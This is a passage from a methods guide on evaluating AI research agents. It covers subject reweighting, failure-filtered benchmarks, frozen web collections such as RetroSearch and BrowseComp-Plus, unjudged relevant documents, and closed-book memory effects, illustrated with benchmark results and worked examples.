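| 80% | 20% | 15.9% | 9.4% | o3-mini |
| 50% | 50% | 11.9% | 9.8% | o3-mini |
| 20% | 80% | 7.9% | 10.1% | DeepSeek-R1 |

The two models would tie if mathematics made up about 35% of the questions, but it makes up 41% of the actual benchmark. *A Human-Centered Critique of the Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark* asks whether that share reflects useful knowledge or merely who contributed, what the prizes rewarded and which answers were easy to check. On the full text-only set, o3-mini leads 13.4% to 8.5%. If all eight subject groups counted equally, it would lead 10.0% to 8.5%, so much of its lead comes from the amount of mathematics. Phan and colleagues warn against reading much into small differences when scores are this close to zero, so the table is better evidence about the effect of weighting than about the two models.

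Evaluators can correct for the mix by reweighting. They calculate each system's average score in each subject, then combine the averages using the subject's share of the target population:

$$\hat{\mu} = \sum_k w_k \bar{s}_k$$

Here $\bar{s}_k$ is the system's average score on the benchmark's questions in subject $k$, and $w_k$ is the share of the target population's questions in that subject, estimated from user logs where they exist.

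Law and finance make up 40 of the 110 questions in the Step-DeepResearch test set. Suppose system X scores 80% on law and finance and 60% on everything else, while system Y scores 65% on both. X wins on the test set, 67% to 65%. But if only 10% of users' questions concern law and finance, weighting the scores to match gives X 0.1 × 80 + 0.9 × 60 = 62%, and Y wins.

Reweighting can't help with a subject that has no questions, and if a subject has only a few, a large weight magnifies the random error in its average. The subject labels may also miss a difference that matters more, such as whether users write clear or vague requests. *APEX-Accounting* removed 24 tasks on which a model should refuse or ask for clarification, because there were few of them and they would have needed a human to reply. Reweighting the remaining tasks can't show how well a system handles those situations.

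A failure filter, which keeps only the questions a model gets wrong, also changes the mix of subjects. Suppose a pool has 500 medical and 500 legal questions, and the filtering model gets 90% of the medical questions and 50% of the legal ones right. The filter keeps 50 medical questions and 250 legal ones, so the legal share rises from 50% to about 83%. Reweighting can restore the balance between subjects, but the 50 remaining medical questions are still the ones that the filtering model got wrong.

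### Filtering with less distortion

Filtering a benchmark's questions can save money and make differences between models easier to see. Gupta, Ross and colleagues (2024) make the best case for it in *Improving Model Evaluation using SMART Filtering of Benchmark Datasets*. They ran seven strong open models on three multiple-choice benchmarks and dropped questions that all seven answered correctly with high confidence. They also thinned out near-duplicates and removed questions that the models could answer from the options alone, which suggests that those questions had appeared in training data.

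Question selection cut ARC, a school science benchmark, from 3,530 questions to 1,097 but barely changed the ranking of 11 models. The gap between Qwen2-72B and Mixtral-8x22B grew from 2.3 points to 6.8. On average across the three benchmarks, the shorter versions also agreed better with Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes between pairs of answers. That ranking depends on whose prompts Chatbot Arena collects.

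The ranking survived because a question that every model answers correctly adds the same amount to every model's total. Removing such questions leaves the differences between totals unchanged but widens the differences in accuracy, because there are fewer questions. A filter that keeps only the questions model A fails removes those that only A's rivals get wrong, so A loses the lead it gained from them.

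The next table uses the same 1,000-question example and adds model C, which also averages 70% but is not used for filtering. The three models' weak spots are unrelated. The scores come from fresh runs and assume that every answer key is right. The last column shows how filtering would affect the wrong keys if 5% of the keys in the pool were wrong.

| Rule | Questions left | A | B | C | Wrong keys |
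|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 1,000 | 70% | 70% | 70% | 5% |
| Keep if A failed | 300 | 40% | 70% | 70% | 15% |
| Keep if A and B both failed | 90 | 40% | 40% | 70% | 37% |
| Keep if A or B failed | 510 | 58% | 58% | 70% | 9% |

Filtering questions with several models puts those models on equal terms, but a model not used for filtering, such as C, still has an advantage. Keeping only the questions that all the filtering models fail leaves the fewest questions and the highest share of errors, which is a reason to be wary of the rule behind Humanity's Last Exam. Dropping a question only when every filtering model gets it right takes more compute but distorts the results less. Real models share many weak spots, so the gaps between them would usually be smaller than those in the table.

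Evaluators should run the filtering models again after choosing the questions, because the answers used for selection are wrong by design. When Phan and colleagues did this, GPT-4o scored 2.7% and o1 scored 8.0%, although the filter had required them to fail almost every question. The researchers kept the questions that the models now got right. A rerun removes the artificial zero, but the filtering models are still at a disadvantage, as A's 40% shows. DeepSeek-R1, which was not in the filter, scored 8.5% on the text-only questions, and o1 scored 7.8%. Without scores on the unfiltered submissions, nobody can tell whether that gap comes from ability or selection.

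The best remedy is to report every system's score on the unfiltered pool beside its filtered score. If that takes too much grading, an evaluator can keep a random sample of the discarded questions. Gupta and colleagues kept 10% of their easy questions to stay closer to the original benchmark. An evaluator could also count each of those questions ten times. In the example, the evaluator would grade the 300 questions that A failed and a random 70 of the 700 that it passed. On a rerun, A would score 40% on the 300 and about 83% on the 70. The weighted average, (300 × 0.40 + 700 × 0.83) / 1,000, recovers A's true score of 70% with 370 graded answers instead of 1,000, though with more random error.

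Another check is to filter the same pool twice with separate sets of models, as *AutoBaxBuilder* did, and compare the two rankings. Published results should name the filtering models and any closely related models, so readers know which scores the selection may have lowered.

Outside researchers can do some of this work if the evaluator publishes the result for every question. The Stanford AIMS Lab has released such data for 19 models on 1,792 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, with 39% of the results filled in. Researchers could use the data to try other subject weights or stricter filters, but not to undo the original filter, because the data covers only questions that passed it.

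## Building a fixed collection of sources

After choosing the questions, the evaluator decides where systems may look for answers. One option is to replace the live web with a fixed source collection, a stored set of documents also called a snapshot, cache or corpus.

### Why evaluators freeze the sources

The web changes over time, so a system tested in March and another tested in September take different tests. *LongSearchEval* (2026), a benchmark whose grader revisits the pages that systems cite, warns that these pages may change, redirect, disappear or become blocked.

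A question can also become easier even when no new facts have emerged. *Deep Research Bench* (Bosse, Evans and colleagues, 2025), a set of web research tasks with answers worked out by people, gives the example of someone publishing an analysis that summarizes existing information. A task that once took many searches may then take one. Benchmark answers can also leak onto the web. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues) cites a finding that the data-sharing site Hugging Face alone exposed 3% of the answers to Humanity's Last Exam.

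Search rankings change too, and commercial search companies don't disclose how their rankings work. This matters because the retriever, the component that ranks documents for a query, has a large effect on scores. Chen and colleagues ran the same models on the same documents with two retrievers. BM25 ranks documents by the query words they contain, with more weight on rare words. Qwen3-Embedding-8B uses a neural network to compare meanings. GPT-4.1 answered 14.6% of the questions correctly with BM25 and 35.4% with Qwen3-Embedding-8B. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy rose from 14.3% to 36.8%.

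If each system uses its own search engine, the score measures the model and the engine together. That suits someone choosing a product, but it doesn't show which model is better at research.

### What a frozen collection cannot test

A fixed collection cannot measure how well a system handles this week's news, and it tests only some of the ways people use the web. The agents in Deep Research Bench (language models that search and read in repeated steps) could read stored pages but not click or scroll. Chen and colleagues removed 42 questions that depended on Google Maps distances, because a stored map page can't calculate a new route. Live pages also time out or block automated readers, while a database of stored pages nearly always responds. The test therefore doesn't measure how well a system works around such failures.

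Most commercial products can't use a fixed collection of sources because they come with their own search. Bosse and colleagues had to test products such as OpenAI's Deep Research on the live web. They also had to leave out about a quarter of the tasks, which require blocking pages that already contain the answer, because they couldn't do that inside someone else's product.

Some developers use both a stored collection and the live web. *Effective Reinforcement Learning for Agentic Search by Recycling Zero-Variance Queries During Training* (2026) describes an agent that was trained to search a stored collection and then tested on the live web. Those tests show whether the skill transfers, but other researchers can't repeat them exactly.

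### RetroSearch: a crawl for each task

RetroSearch is the frozen search system behind Deep Research Bench. FutureSearch, a company that provides AI-based research and forecasts, built both. The benchmark had 89 tasks in 2025, ranging from finding a single number to gathering the main evidence on a broad question. FutureSearch now lists 169 tasks.

FutureSearch collects the pages for each task before any agent attempts it:

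1. A program searches for background on the task's subject.
2. It uses the background to write more specific searches. For a task about notable cybersecurity incidents between 2015 and 2024, these include searches for ransomware attacks, large data breaches, annual security reports and estimates of financial damage.
3. It expands each of those searches in the same way.
4. A scraping service downloads the pages found, and the database stores both the original code and a cleaned text version.

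Bosse and colleagues chose not to have an agent run this crawl. An agent would tend to collect the pages that similar agents look for, which could favor those agents in the test.

Broader tasks need more pages. The median task that involved finding a number had 15,284 stored pages, while the median evidence-gathering task had 110,946. One evidence task asks for 20 items on how language models affect the environment, which a system could reasonably look for in many places. During the test, agents can also read pages stored for other tasks if those pages date from the same time window.

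When an agent searches, RetroSearch processes the query in five steps:

1. It sends the query to Serper, a service that returns live Google results.
2. It looks for a stored copy of each result in its database and in other archives, including Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages.
3. It removes any result that has no stored copy.
4. A small language model writes a new snippet for each remaining result.
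5. It returns the results in Google's format.

The fourth step is needed because Google's own snippets may describe a newer version of the page than the stored one. The model writes each snippet from the first 5,096 characters of the stored page, so the snippet can't include an answer that appears further down, and the agent has to open the page to find it.

#### The leak from live rankings

RetroSearch freezes the pages, but a live search still determines their order. Suppose a task asks what researchers knew about a drug's safety in early 2025. A year later, regulators withdraw the drug because of an obscure 2024 report, and news coverage makes the report widely known. The live search now ranks the report near the top, so an agent finds it immediately, though a researcher in 2025 might have missed it.

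Bosse and colleagues acknowledge this leak, but they assumed its effect was minimal, took no steps to prevent it and planned to study it later. FutureSearch's website still describes the same five steps. Wang, Wang and Deng (2026) add in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* that the same query can return different results in different runs, which undermines part of the reason for freezing the pages.

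The live search can also make the collection less useful as it ages. New pages will gradually replace stored ones in Google's results, and RetroSearch removes the new pages from what the agent sees. For example, the agent might see eight of Google's ten results at first but only three a year later, even though the database still holds every page it stored.

#### Live scores and frozen scores

Bosse and colleagues ran agents built on 11 models. Each agent attempted every task twice on the live web and twice with RetroSearch. Scores range from 0 to 1. The table shows seven of the models.

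| Model | Live web | RetroSearch | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.51 | 0.46 | −0.05 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 0.49 | 0.44 | −0.05 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, non-thinking | 0.48 | 0.39 | −0.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.45 | 0.46 | +0.01 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.42 | 0.40 | −0.02 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.27 | 0.23 | −0.04 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.20 | 0.24 | +0.04 |

Nine of the 11 models scored lower with RetroSearch than on the live web, and the average drop across all 11 was about 0.03. The RetroSearch and live-web rankings were similar, with a rank correlation of about 0.92. RetroSearch therefore separated strong agents from weak ones about as well as the live web did, but it was less reliable for close comparisons. The non-thinking Claude model led Gemini 2.5 Pro by 0.03 on the live web but trailed it by 0.07 with RetroSearch. Some of that change may be noise, since there were only 89 tasks and two runs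 of each.

The researchers collected all the results within two months, so the web had little time to diverge from the stored pages. The comparison mainly tests how well the crawl covered what agents looked for. It provides little evidence of how RetroSearch would compare with the live web after a year or two.

If a crawl misses the page with the key information, every agent fails the task, but if it misses misleading pages, the task becomes easier. Bosse and colleagues consider missing misleading pages especially important, because an evaluator can predict the path to the right answer more easily than the many paths to wrong ones. They crawl widely to try to include both kinds of pages.

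Common Crawl fills only some of the gaps. Many sites block its crawler, including most news sources, so it is weakest on current events.

A crawl for each task also has to happen at the right time. Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, tested agents on 1,417 forecasting questions with a frozen collection of 15 million documents, also served through RetroSearch. Wang, Wang and Deng point out that the crawl for each question took place while its outcome was still unknown. An evaluator can't go back and do that crawl for questions about an earlier period.

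### BrowseComp-Plus: pages gathered around known answers

OpenAI's BrowseComp benchmark has 1,266 questions about obscure facts. For one question, the system must find the title of a publication about cultural traditions, scientific processes and culinary innovations, given clues about its three authors. The answer is "The Fundamentals of Bread Making: The Science of Bread." The original benchmark supplies questions and answers but no documents, so systems search the live web.

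For BrowseComp-Plus, Chen and colleagues assembled a collection that contains the evidence for each answer. They gave OpenAI's o3 model the question and the correct answer, and asked it to find web pages that supported each clue. Knowing the answer made the search much easier, because the questions are hard to solve from the clues alone.

They then downloaded the pages, and 14 university students spent more than 400 hours checking them. The students had to mark the passage that supported each clue, then decide whether the evidence as a whole answered the question. If it didn't, they searched for more pages for at least 20 minutes before giving up. On sampled questions, the students agreed with one another more than 80% of the time.

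| Stage | Questions left | Questions lost | Main reason for the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original BrowseComp | 1,266 | | |
| o3 looks for evidence | 1,142 | 124 | o3 lacked confidence or formatted its reply wrongly |
| Researchers download the pages | 1,005 | 137 | At least one page did not exist or could not be downloaded |
| Students check the evidence | 830 | 175 | The evidence was incomplete and the students could not complete it |

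About a third of the questions were dropped. The remaining questions are those whose evidence o3 or the students could find, on pages that a scraper could download. Questions that depend on blocked sites or very obscure pages were more likely to be dropped, so the remaining questions are less likely to reveal when a system is unusually good at finding such pages.

The download rule also removes a larger share of the questions that need many pages. If each page downloads with probability $p$, independently of the others, a question that needs $k$ pages is kept with probability $p^k$. With $p = 0.98$, that probability is 96% for two pages, 82% for ten, and 55% for 30. Open-ended questions may well draw on 30 pages, and for those it makes more sense to drop the missing pages and check whether the rest still support the main answers.

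The collection also needs pages that don't answer the question, or searching would be too easy. GPT-4o broke each question into about seven simpler ones, such as which publications mention culinary innovations. The researchers sent these to a Google search service, which returned up to 100 results for each one. They then downloaded the pages and removed duplicates, which left 100,195 documents in the collection, with an average of 6.1 evidence documents per question.

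Chen and colleagues warn that using o3 may have biased the collection toward pages that o3 finds easily. Because o3 already had the answers, this bias is weaker than the bias from keeping only the questions that o3 could answer. It could still help systems that search in a similar way, since another system might look for equally good evidence on a page that may not be in the collection.

#### Adapting the method to open-ended questions

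Every BrowseComp question has one short answer, and Chen and colleagues removed 13 questions because the answer was ambiguous or not unique. For one of them, the expected answer was the username of a story's author, but the story credited three.

Their procedure needs changes for questions with several good answers. One example is the earlier question about what research shows on social media and teenagers' mental health. If the evaluator gives the model the answer "the average effect is small" and asks for supporting pages, the collection will lean toward studies that found small effects. A system that concludes heavy users suffer most will find less evidence for its answer, even though that answer may be just as good.

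The evaluator could instead list the defensible answers and use more than one model to search for evidence for each. Experts on different sides of the question could add sources that the models missed. A page that supports none of the listed answers isn't necessarily a distraction, because it might support a good answer that nobody listed.

### DeepResearchGym: a general crawl

An evaluator can avoid choosing pages for each question by using a crawl that someone made for other purposes. Ning, Coelho and colleagues (2025), in *DeepResearchGym*, describe a free search service for two such crawls:

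| | ClueWeb22-B | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the pages | 2022 | Late 2024 |
| English pages in the service | About 87 million | More than 180 million |
| Selection | Popular pages that a commercial search engine rated as likely to satisfy users, with spam removed | A Common Crawl snapshot after filtering and removal of duplicates |
| Main strength | Higher quality | More recent |
| Access | Requires a research license | Immediate |

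One of the service's two functions is search, which takes a query and returns a ranked list of documents. A neural network has converted every document into a list of 1,024 numbers that represents its meaning, and it does the same to the query. The search returns the documents whose numbers are closest to the query's. Comparing the query with every document would be slow, so the service uses an approximate method that examines only some of them. The approximation reduces accuracy only slightly. In a test with real search queries, the top 100 results contained about 78% of the pages users had clicked, and examining five times as many candidates raised that by less than half a percentage point.

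The fetch function takes a web address and returns the text of the page as the crawler captured it. A system's report cites web addresses, and the live page may have changed since the crawl, so a grader who opens it could mark a sound citation as false.

Unlike RetroSearch, DeepResearchGym does its own ranking, so later events don't affect the order of results. Researchers can also run the whole system on their own computers, inspect it, or replace the retriever.

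DeepResearchGym takes its open-ended questions from Researchy Questions, a set of about 96,000 queries from Bing's search logs that each led people to open several documents. Ning and colleagues used the 1,000 test queries with the most clicked documents. They graded reports partly by key point recall, the share of important points from the clicked pages that a report contains. The ranking of systems stayed mostly the same when the researchers replaced commercial search with DeepResearchGym.

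That result may not carry over to other questions. The query logs record clicks on ClueWeb22 pages, so the collection contains the pages that the graders use, but it may lack the pages needed for new questions. For example, ClueWeb22 can't support the question about social media research up to June 2026 because it has nothing published after 2022. Ning and colleagues list weak coverage of recent and time-sensitive subjects as a limitation.

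#### Archives with dates

News archives solve some of the timing problems, because each page has a date. *FutureSim* (2026) tests forecasting agents on 7.36 million articles from 141 news sources. At each simulated date, the agent can read only articles published by then. An evaluator can use the same archive for many dates.

Wang, Wang and Deng built a similar archive for questions posed as of July 1, 2026. It holds about 20.1 million captures of news pages and 684 Wikipedia articles, each in its last version before that date. They chose the Wikipedia articles to match the subjects of their questions, so the collection is not entirely general. The ranking uses only documents in the archive, so a query returns the same results every time.

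News archives often lack pages from companies, regulators and industry sites. To reach these, Wang, Wang and Deng added a live search that supplies up to half of the results. A language model checks whether each live page contains only text that was public before the cutoff date. The model isn't shown the question or the answer, so the answer can't influence which pages it blocks. It withheld 16% of the 302,561 pages it reviewed. Live search gives systems more to read, but its results can change from one run to the next. Evaluators who combine the two sources should therefore also report scores for the archive alone.

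### Giving every system the same passages

The simplest alternative is to skip the search and put the same passages in every system's prompt. This takes few resources, and differences between scores can't come from the search engine or the choice of queries.

Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 all the evidence documents for each question, and it answered 93.5% correctly, compared with 14.6% when it had to search with BM25. People reviewed the questions it missed and confirmed that the documents were sufficient, so GPT-4.1 had made reasoning errors. This experiment is a useful check on any fixed collection, because if a capable model fails a question even with all the evidence, the evidence may be incomplete.

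But the method tests only reading and writing. In BrowseComp-Plus, finding the evidence is most of the difficulty. With open-ended questions, whoever selects the passages also strongly influences the answer. If six of eight passages report that social media harms teenagers, most systems will probably conclude the same, and the evaluation won't show whether they would have looked for evidence on the other side. Running each system with and without the supplied passages separates searching from reading and writing, because a system that does well only with the passages has trouble searching.

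### What to record

A score from a fixed collection is hard to interpret unless readers know how the evaluator built the collection. The table gives invented examples for the question about teenagers and social media.

| Record | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Crawl date for each page | June 12, 2026 | Shows whether a study had appeared when the crawler ran |
| Queries, and who or what wrote them | "social media teen depression long-term study", written by a named model | Shows which answers the crawl looked for and which it neglected |
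| Failed pages, with reasons | A journal article behind a paywall, after three attempts | Identifies missing evidence |
| Blocked sites | A newspaper that refuses crawlers | Shows which kinds of source are absent |
| Search settings | Retriever and version, number of results, length of each passage | Lets others repeat the search |
| Requests for missing pages | A system asked for a health agency's report that was not in the collection | Shows where the collection failed a system |

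The list of blocked sites should separate those that refused the crawler from those the evaluator hid on purpose. Deep Research Bench hides some sources by design, because about a quarter of its tasks ask agents to reproduce a published analysis without seeing it.

The search settings can matter as much as the documents. To save money, Chen and colleagues showed systems only the first 512 tokens (words or parts of words) of each result. For 13.5% of the questions, the answer came after that point in every document that contained it. When the researchers also let GPT-4.1 open full documents, its accuracy rose from 35.4% to 43.6%.

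Evaluators often can't publish the pages themselves, because other people own the copyright. Wang, Wang and Deng plan to release a list of the news captures and Wikipedia versions they used, along with code that rebuilds the archive. Such a list works only while the public archives keep those pages, so the evaluator should also keep a private copy.

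## How a fixed collection changes scores and rankings

A fixed collection gives every system the same documents, but it can still favor one system over another. Suppose ten documents on the web are relevant to a question and the collection holds six of them. Systems A and B each find five of the ten, so they have the same recall (the share of relevant documents a system finds). But all five of A's documents are in the collection, and only two of B's are.

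| System | Found on the web | True recall | Found in the collection | Measured recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 of 10 | 0.50 | 5 of 6 | 0.83 |
| B | 5 of 10 | 0.50 | 2 of 6 | 0.33 |

Gaps in a collection do less harm if they are random. If the four missing documents were a random draw from the ten, a system that finds five would on average find three of the six stored ones, which gives the correct recall of 0.50. The typical error would be about 0.14 on one question and about 0.014 on the average of 100 questions. Gaps related to how a system searches do more harm because they shift its score in the same direction across many questions.

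A document missing from the collection can also weaken the answer, but a document that is in the collection without a relevance judgment can still help a system write a good answer. The unjudged document distorts the search score, but it affects the answer's score only if the grader checks citations against the list of judged documents.

### Relevant documents that nobody judged

Nobody can read a whole collection for every question, so evaluators usually judge only part of it, called a pool. The practice dates from the 1970s, and TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations, made it widespread. Evaluators run several systems and merge the top results from each (the first 100, for example) into one list. Assessors judge the documents on that list, and under most scoring rules every other document counts as irrelevant.

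A new system may find relevant documents that none of the earlier systems found, and it gets no credit for them. Suppose assessors judged four of the six relevant documents in a collection. One system finds exactly those four and scores 4/4. Another finds two of them plus the two unjudged ones and scores 2/4, although it also found four relevant documents.

To estimate the size of this problem, researchers remove one group's contribution from a pool and score that group as if it were new. Abbasiantaeb, Meng and colleagues (2025) did this in *Improving the Reusability of Conversational Search Test Collections* for two TREC collections in which users ask a series of related questions. Removing a group's contribution left an average of about 18.6 of its documents unjudged in the collection with 28 contributing systems, and about 7.6 in the one with 38. The number grew as conversations went on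 and systems followed different paths. Systems also retrieve different documents for open-ended questions, so these questions probably need pools from more systems than factual questions do.

Nelson, Bhathena and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Pooled LLM Evaluation for Cost-Effective Retrieval Model Selection*, measured the effect on rankings. They ran 11 search configurations on four benchmarks and had GPT-4.1 judge the top 100 results from each. The configurations fell into six families, five built on different neural models and one on keyword search. For each family in turn, they treated the documents only it had found as irrelevant. The table shows how many times two systems changed places and the largest loss on nDCG@10, which scores a system's first ten results from 0 to 1 and gives more credit for relevant documents near the top.

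| Benchmark | Subject | Rank swaps | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREC-COVID | Research on COVID-19 | 10 | 0.055 |
| FiQA | Financial questions | 8 | 0.033 |
| FinRAGBench-V | Financial documents with tables and figures | 1 | 0.012 |
| Natural Questions | General factual questions | 0 | 0.008 |

The families found more of the same documents on Natural Questions, so removing one family mattered less there.

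Judging the documents that each new system adds to the pool eliminated all 19 swaps. Because systems often retrieve the same documents, the four benchmarks needed about 650,000 judgments, compared with 1.9 million if GPT-4.1 had judged every system separately. But a document that no system found stays unjudged, so measured recall can still be too high for every system. The grading model also makes mistakes. On TREC-COVID, its ranking of systems had a correlation of only 0.69 with the ranking from expert judgments.

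Extending the pool can itself reorder systems on average recall, as in this invented example with two questions:

| | Relevant documents known | E finds | F finds | E's average recall | F's average recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pool | 2 for the first question, 4 for the second | 2 and 1 | 1 and 2 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Extended pool | 8 for the first question, 4 for the second | 2 and 1 | 1 and 2 | 0.25 | 0.31 |

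E still beats F on the first question and F still beats E on the second, but the first question now counts for less. Nelson and colleagues looked for such reversals in nDCG@10 rankings by adding their systems to the pool in 500 random orders. Only systems whose scores differed by less than 0.001 changed places. Evaluators should still recompute every system's score after extending a pool, because older published scores were computed with a different list of relevant documents.

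Many popular benchmarks leave a large number of relevant passages unlabeled. Ban, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Completing Missing Annotation*, ran 25 retrieval systems on 3,657 questions from seven existing test sets. On average, 17.1% of a system's top ten results were relevant passages without a label. The researchers found 29,824 such passages, more than four times the 6,976 that the original assessors had marked as relevant. Two copies of a language model argued for and against the relevance of each passage, and people decided when the copies still disagreed after two rounds. This procedure matched expert labels with 95.2% accuracy, averaged over relevant and irrelevant passages.

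Adding the missing relevance labels changed the rank of 20 of the 25 systems. Newer systems tended to have more unlabeled relevant results, because the original pools came from older systems. The share was 20.8% for Arctic, a recent neural retriever, and 14.6% for the keyword method BM25.

However, a system with more unlabeled results does not always gain more from the new labels. Ban and colleagues also measured how often the top ten results contain at least one relevant passage. The new labels raised this score from 0.42 to 0.65 for BM25 and from 0.76 to 0.87 for Arctic. Arctic already had a relevant passage in the top ten for most questions, so many of its extra relevant passages did not raise its score.

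Unjudged documents can also make a model seem to answer from memory. If a system finds a relevant but unjudged passage and then answers correctly, its search is scored as a failure and its answer as a success. Search success and answer success agreed on 70% of questions before the researchers added the missing judgments, and on 84% afterward.

For all these questions, a passage counted as relevant if it supported a listed answer. An open-ended question may have good answers that nobody listed, and a document that supports one of them would count as irrelevant even if a careful assessor read it. Assessors of open-ended questions therefore need to judge whether a document helps answer the question, rather than whether it supports a listed answer.

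### How the best search method changes with the collection

On BrowseComp-Plus, the benchmark that Chen and colleagues built by gathering pages around known answers, neural search far outperformed BM25. In *SAGE*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found the opposite on short-answer questions about scientific papers. They built four collections of roughly 40,000 to 50,000 papers each and gave DR Tulu, an open research agent, one of three search tools. Half of the 1,200 questions have a single paper as the answer, and the rest are open-ended requests for background reading.

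| Search tool, ten results per search | Short-answer questions: correct paper found | Open-ended questions: weighted recall |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 (keywords) | 81.2% | 30.7% |
| gte-Qwen (neural) | 63.0% | 33.0% |
| ReasonIR (neural, trained for reasoning tasks) | 49.3% | 26.2% |

BM25 lost its lead on the open-ended questions, where it scored close to gte-Qwen. Weighted recall measures how many of the expected papers the agent listed. The two papers each question is based on earn two points each, and the papers both of them cite earn one each. Useful papers outside this list earn nothing, and nobody graded the quality of the written answer.

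Hu and colleagues suggest several reasons for the reversal. DR Tulu writes its queries as strings of keywords, while neural retrievers are better suited to ordinary sentences. The papers also average about 13,400 tokens, compared with 6,700 for the documents in BrowseComp-Plus, and their evidence is more spread out. In BrowseComp-Plus, the neural retriever read only the first 4,096 tokens of each document, which usually included the answer.

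Query style can't be the whole explanation. When the researchers tried an agent that writes ordinary sentences, BM25 still found 35.0% of the short-answer papers, while gte-Qwen found 17.5%. The short-answer questions quote the titles of related papers, which gives keyword search exact words to match. The researchers also didn't test Qwen3-Embedding-8B, the neural retriever that did best on BrowseComp-Plus, so some of the difference may come from the retrievers rather than the collections. Evaluators comparing models should run each one with at least one keyword retriever and one neural retriever. A ranking that holds with both is less likely to depend on how well a model's queries suit the search tool.

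The collection also changed the overall difficulty. With live web search, DR Tulu answered 42.0% of the short-answer questions correctly, and GPT-5 answered 71.7%. On the fixed collection, DR Tulu scored between 38.7% and 81.2%, depending on the search tool and the number of results. Its best score is higher than GPT-5's, but comparing the two would be unfair. GPT-5 searched the whole web, while DR Tulu searched at most 50,000 papers, which the researchers had made sure contained the answers.

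### Moving existing questions to a much larger collection

Sharifymoghaddam, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *CMASS*, moved questions from four benchmarks to ClimbMix, a set of 553 million documents that NVIDIA assembled to train language models, independently of the questions. ClimbMix is about 5,500 times the size of the BrowseComp-Plus collection.

Language-model agents split each question into facts and used BM25 to look for a document supporting each one. Other agents searched for other answers that would fit the question. One of the researchers then reviewed the question and its evidence. If a fact had no support, the agents could make limited changes to the question, and they dropped the question if those changes failed.

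| Original benchmark | Typical task | Questions kept | Kept without changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus | Identify something obscure from clues | 80 | 37 |
| Total Recall QA | Count or calculate over a full set of items | 68 | 31 |
| DeepSearchQA | Give a complete list | 71 | 31 |
| HotpotQA | Combine facts from several documents | 204 | 144 |
| Total | | 423 | 243 |

Fewer than one in ten of the 830 BrowseComp-Plus questions survived. Even a collection of 553 million documents lacked some necessary facts. For a question about monthly US gasoline prices from 2020 to 2023, the agents found a table that ended in April 2023, so they shortened the question's period to 2020–2022.

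A failed search doesn't prove that a fact is missing, since BM25 may have failed to retrieve the document. The 423 questions are therefore those whose evidence agents could find with BM25, which may favor systems that also search with it. All the systems in the researchers' own tests used BM25, so the tests can't show how large any advantage is.

The strongest of those systems, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, answered 34 questions incorrectly when it did its own searching. When the researchers put the relevant documents into its prompt, it answered 32 of the 34 correctly. People checked the other two and confirmed that the evidence was sufficient and the model had made a mistake. Missing documents therefore did not cause these failures. The model had either not found the evidence or not used it properly, and the test doesn't show which. It also doesn't show how often questions in the full original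 set lacked evidence, because the researchers had already removed those questions.

Counting the relevant documents a system finds can also be misleading. On HotpotQA, Sol found only 17.2% of the relevant documents, but they supported 90.2% of the facts it needed. Large collections contain many documents that repeat one another, and about 40% of the documents in ClimbMix have at least one copy or near copy. On Total Recall QA, two weaker models found a larger share of the relevant documents than Sol but answered fewer questions correctly. For open-ended questions, evaluators should count the distinct pieces of necessary information a system found.

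Unjudged documents remain a problem at this scale. The three tested systems returned 41,312 unjudged question-document pairs. To save effort, the researchers judged only the 4,403 that contained certain key phrases, and 3,102 of these were relevant. The remaining unjudged pairs still count as irrelevant, so a system that finds evidence in unusual wording may lose credit.

### Scores that come from memory

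A model can answer some questions without searching. Evaluators measure this by running it on the same questions with every tool turned off, which gives its closed-book score. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues did this for three models.

| Benchmark | GPT-6.1 Sol: closed-book → with search | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen 3.5 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus | 52.5% → 85.0% | 16.3% → 27.5% | 5.0% → 16.3% |
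| Total Recall QA | 86.8% → 94.1% | 50.0% → 66.2% | 39.7% → 57.4% |
| DeepSearchQA | 70.4% → 90.1% | 23.9% → 38.0% | 12.7% → 39.4% |
| HotpotQA | 89.7% → 94.6% | 36.8% → 65.7% | 27.5% → 70.1% |

Sol's 94.6% on HotpotQA is weak evidence of its ability to search, because it scored 89.7% without searching. Gemma scored higher than Qwen from memory but lower with search.

Subtracting the closed-book score understates the value of search for a strong model, because it has few points left to gain. A fairer measure is the share of the missing points that search recovers:

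$$\frac{\text{score with search} - \text{closed-book score}}{100 - \text{closed-book score}}$$

On HotpotQA, this gives 48% for Sol, 46% for Gemma and 59% for Qwen. On BrowseComp-Plus, it gives 68% for Sol, 13% for Gemma and 12% for Qwen. The researchers ran each test only once, so small differences may be random.

*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) presents evidence that memory affects rankings as well as scores. Without any tools, the best model answered 44.5% of the original BrowseComp questions correctly in at least one of four attempts. The developers had people write 335 new questions, each of which depended on an obscure fact published within the previous 90 days. Every model scored below 2% on these without search. People found the two sets about equally hard, solving 30% of the BrowseComp questions and 31% of the new ones.

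With search, 11 models scored between 51% and 77% on BrowseComp and between 28% and 43% on the new questions. GLM 5.1 led DeepSeek v3.2 by 16.6 points on BrowseComp but trailed it by 3.7 points on the new questions. Rankings on BrowseComp had a correlation of 0.87 with rankings on a Chinese version of the test, but only 0.74 with rankings on the new questions. For scores, the correlations were 0.79 and 0.53. This is moderate evidence that memory influenced the BrowseComp ranking. Eleven models are too few to measure the change precisely, and the new questions cover a different mix of topics.

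In another *LiveBrowseComp* experiment, the developers removed from the BrowseComp-Plus collection every document that supported the correct answers and left the misleading ones. Six models averaged 26.1% without search and 6.2% when they searched what remained, apparently because they dropped correct answers that they couldn't confirm. The developers regard this as a weakness, but a user who wants sourced answers might prefer a system that drops a claim it can't support. Either way, models that know more lose the most, so gaps in a collection can narrow the differences between models.

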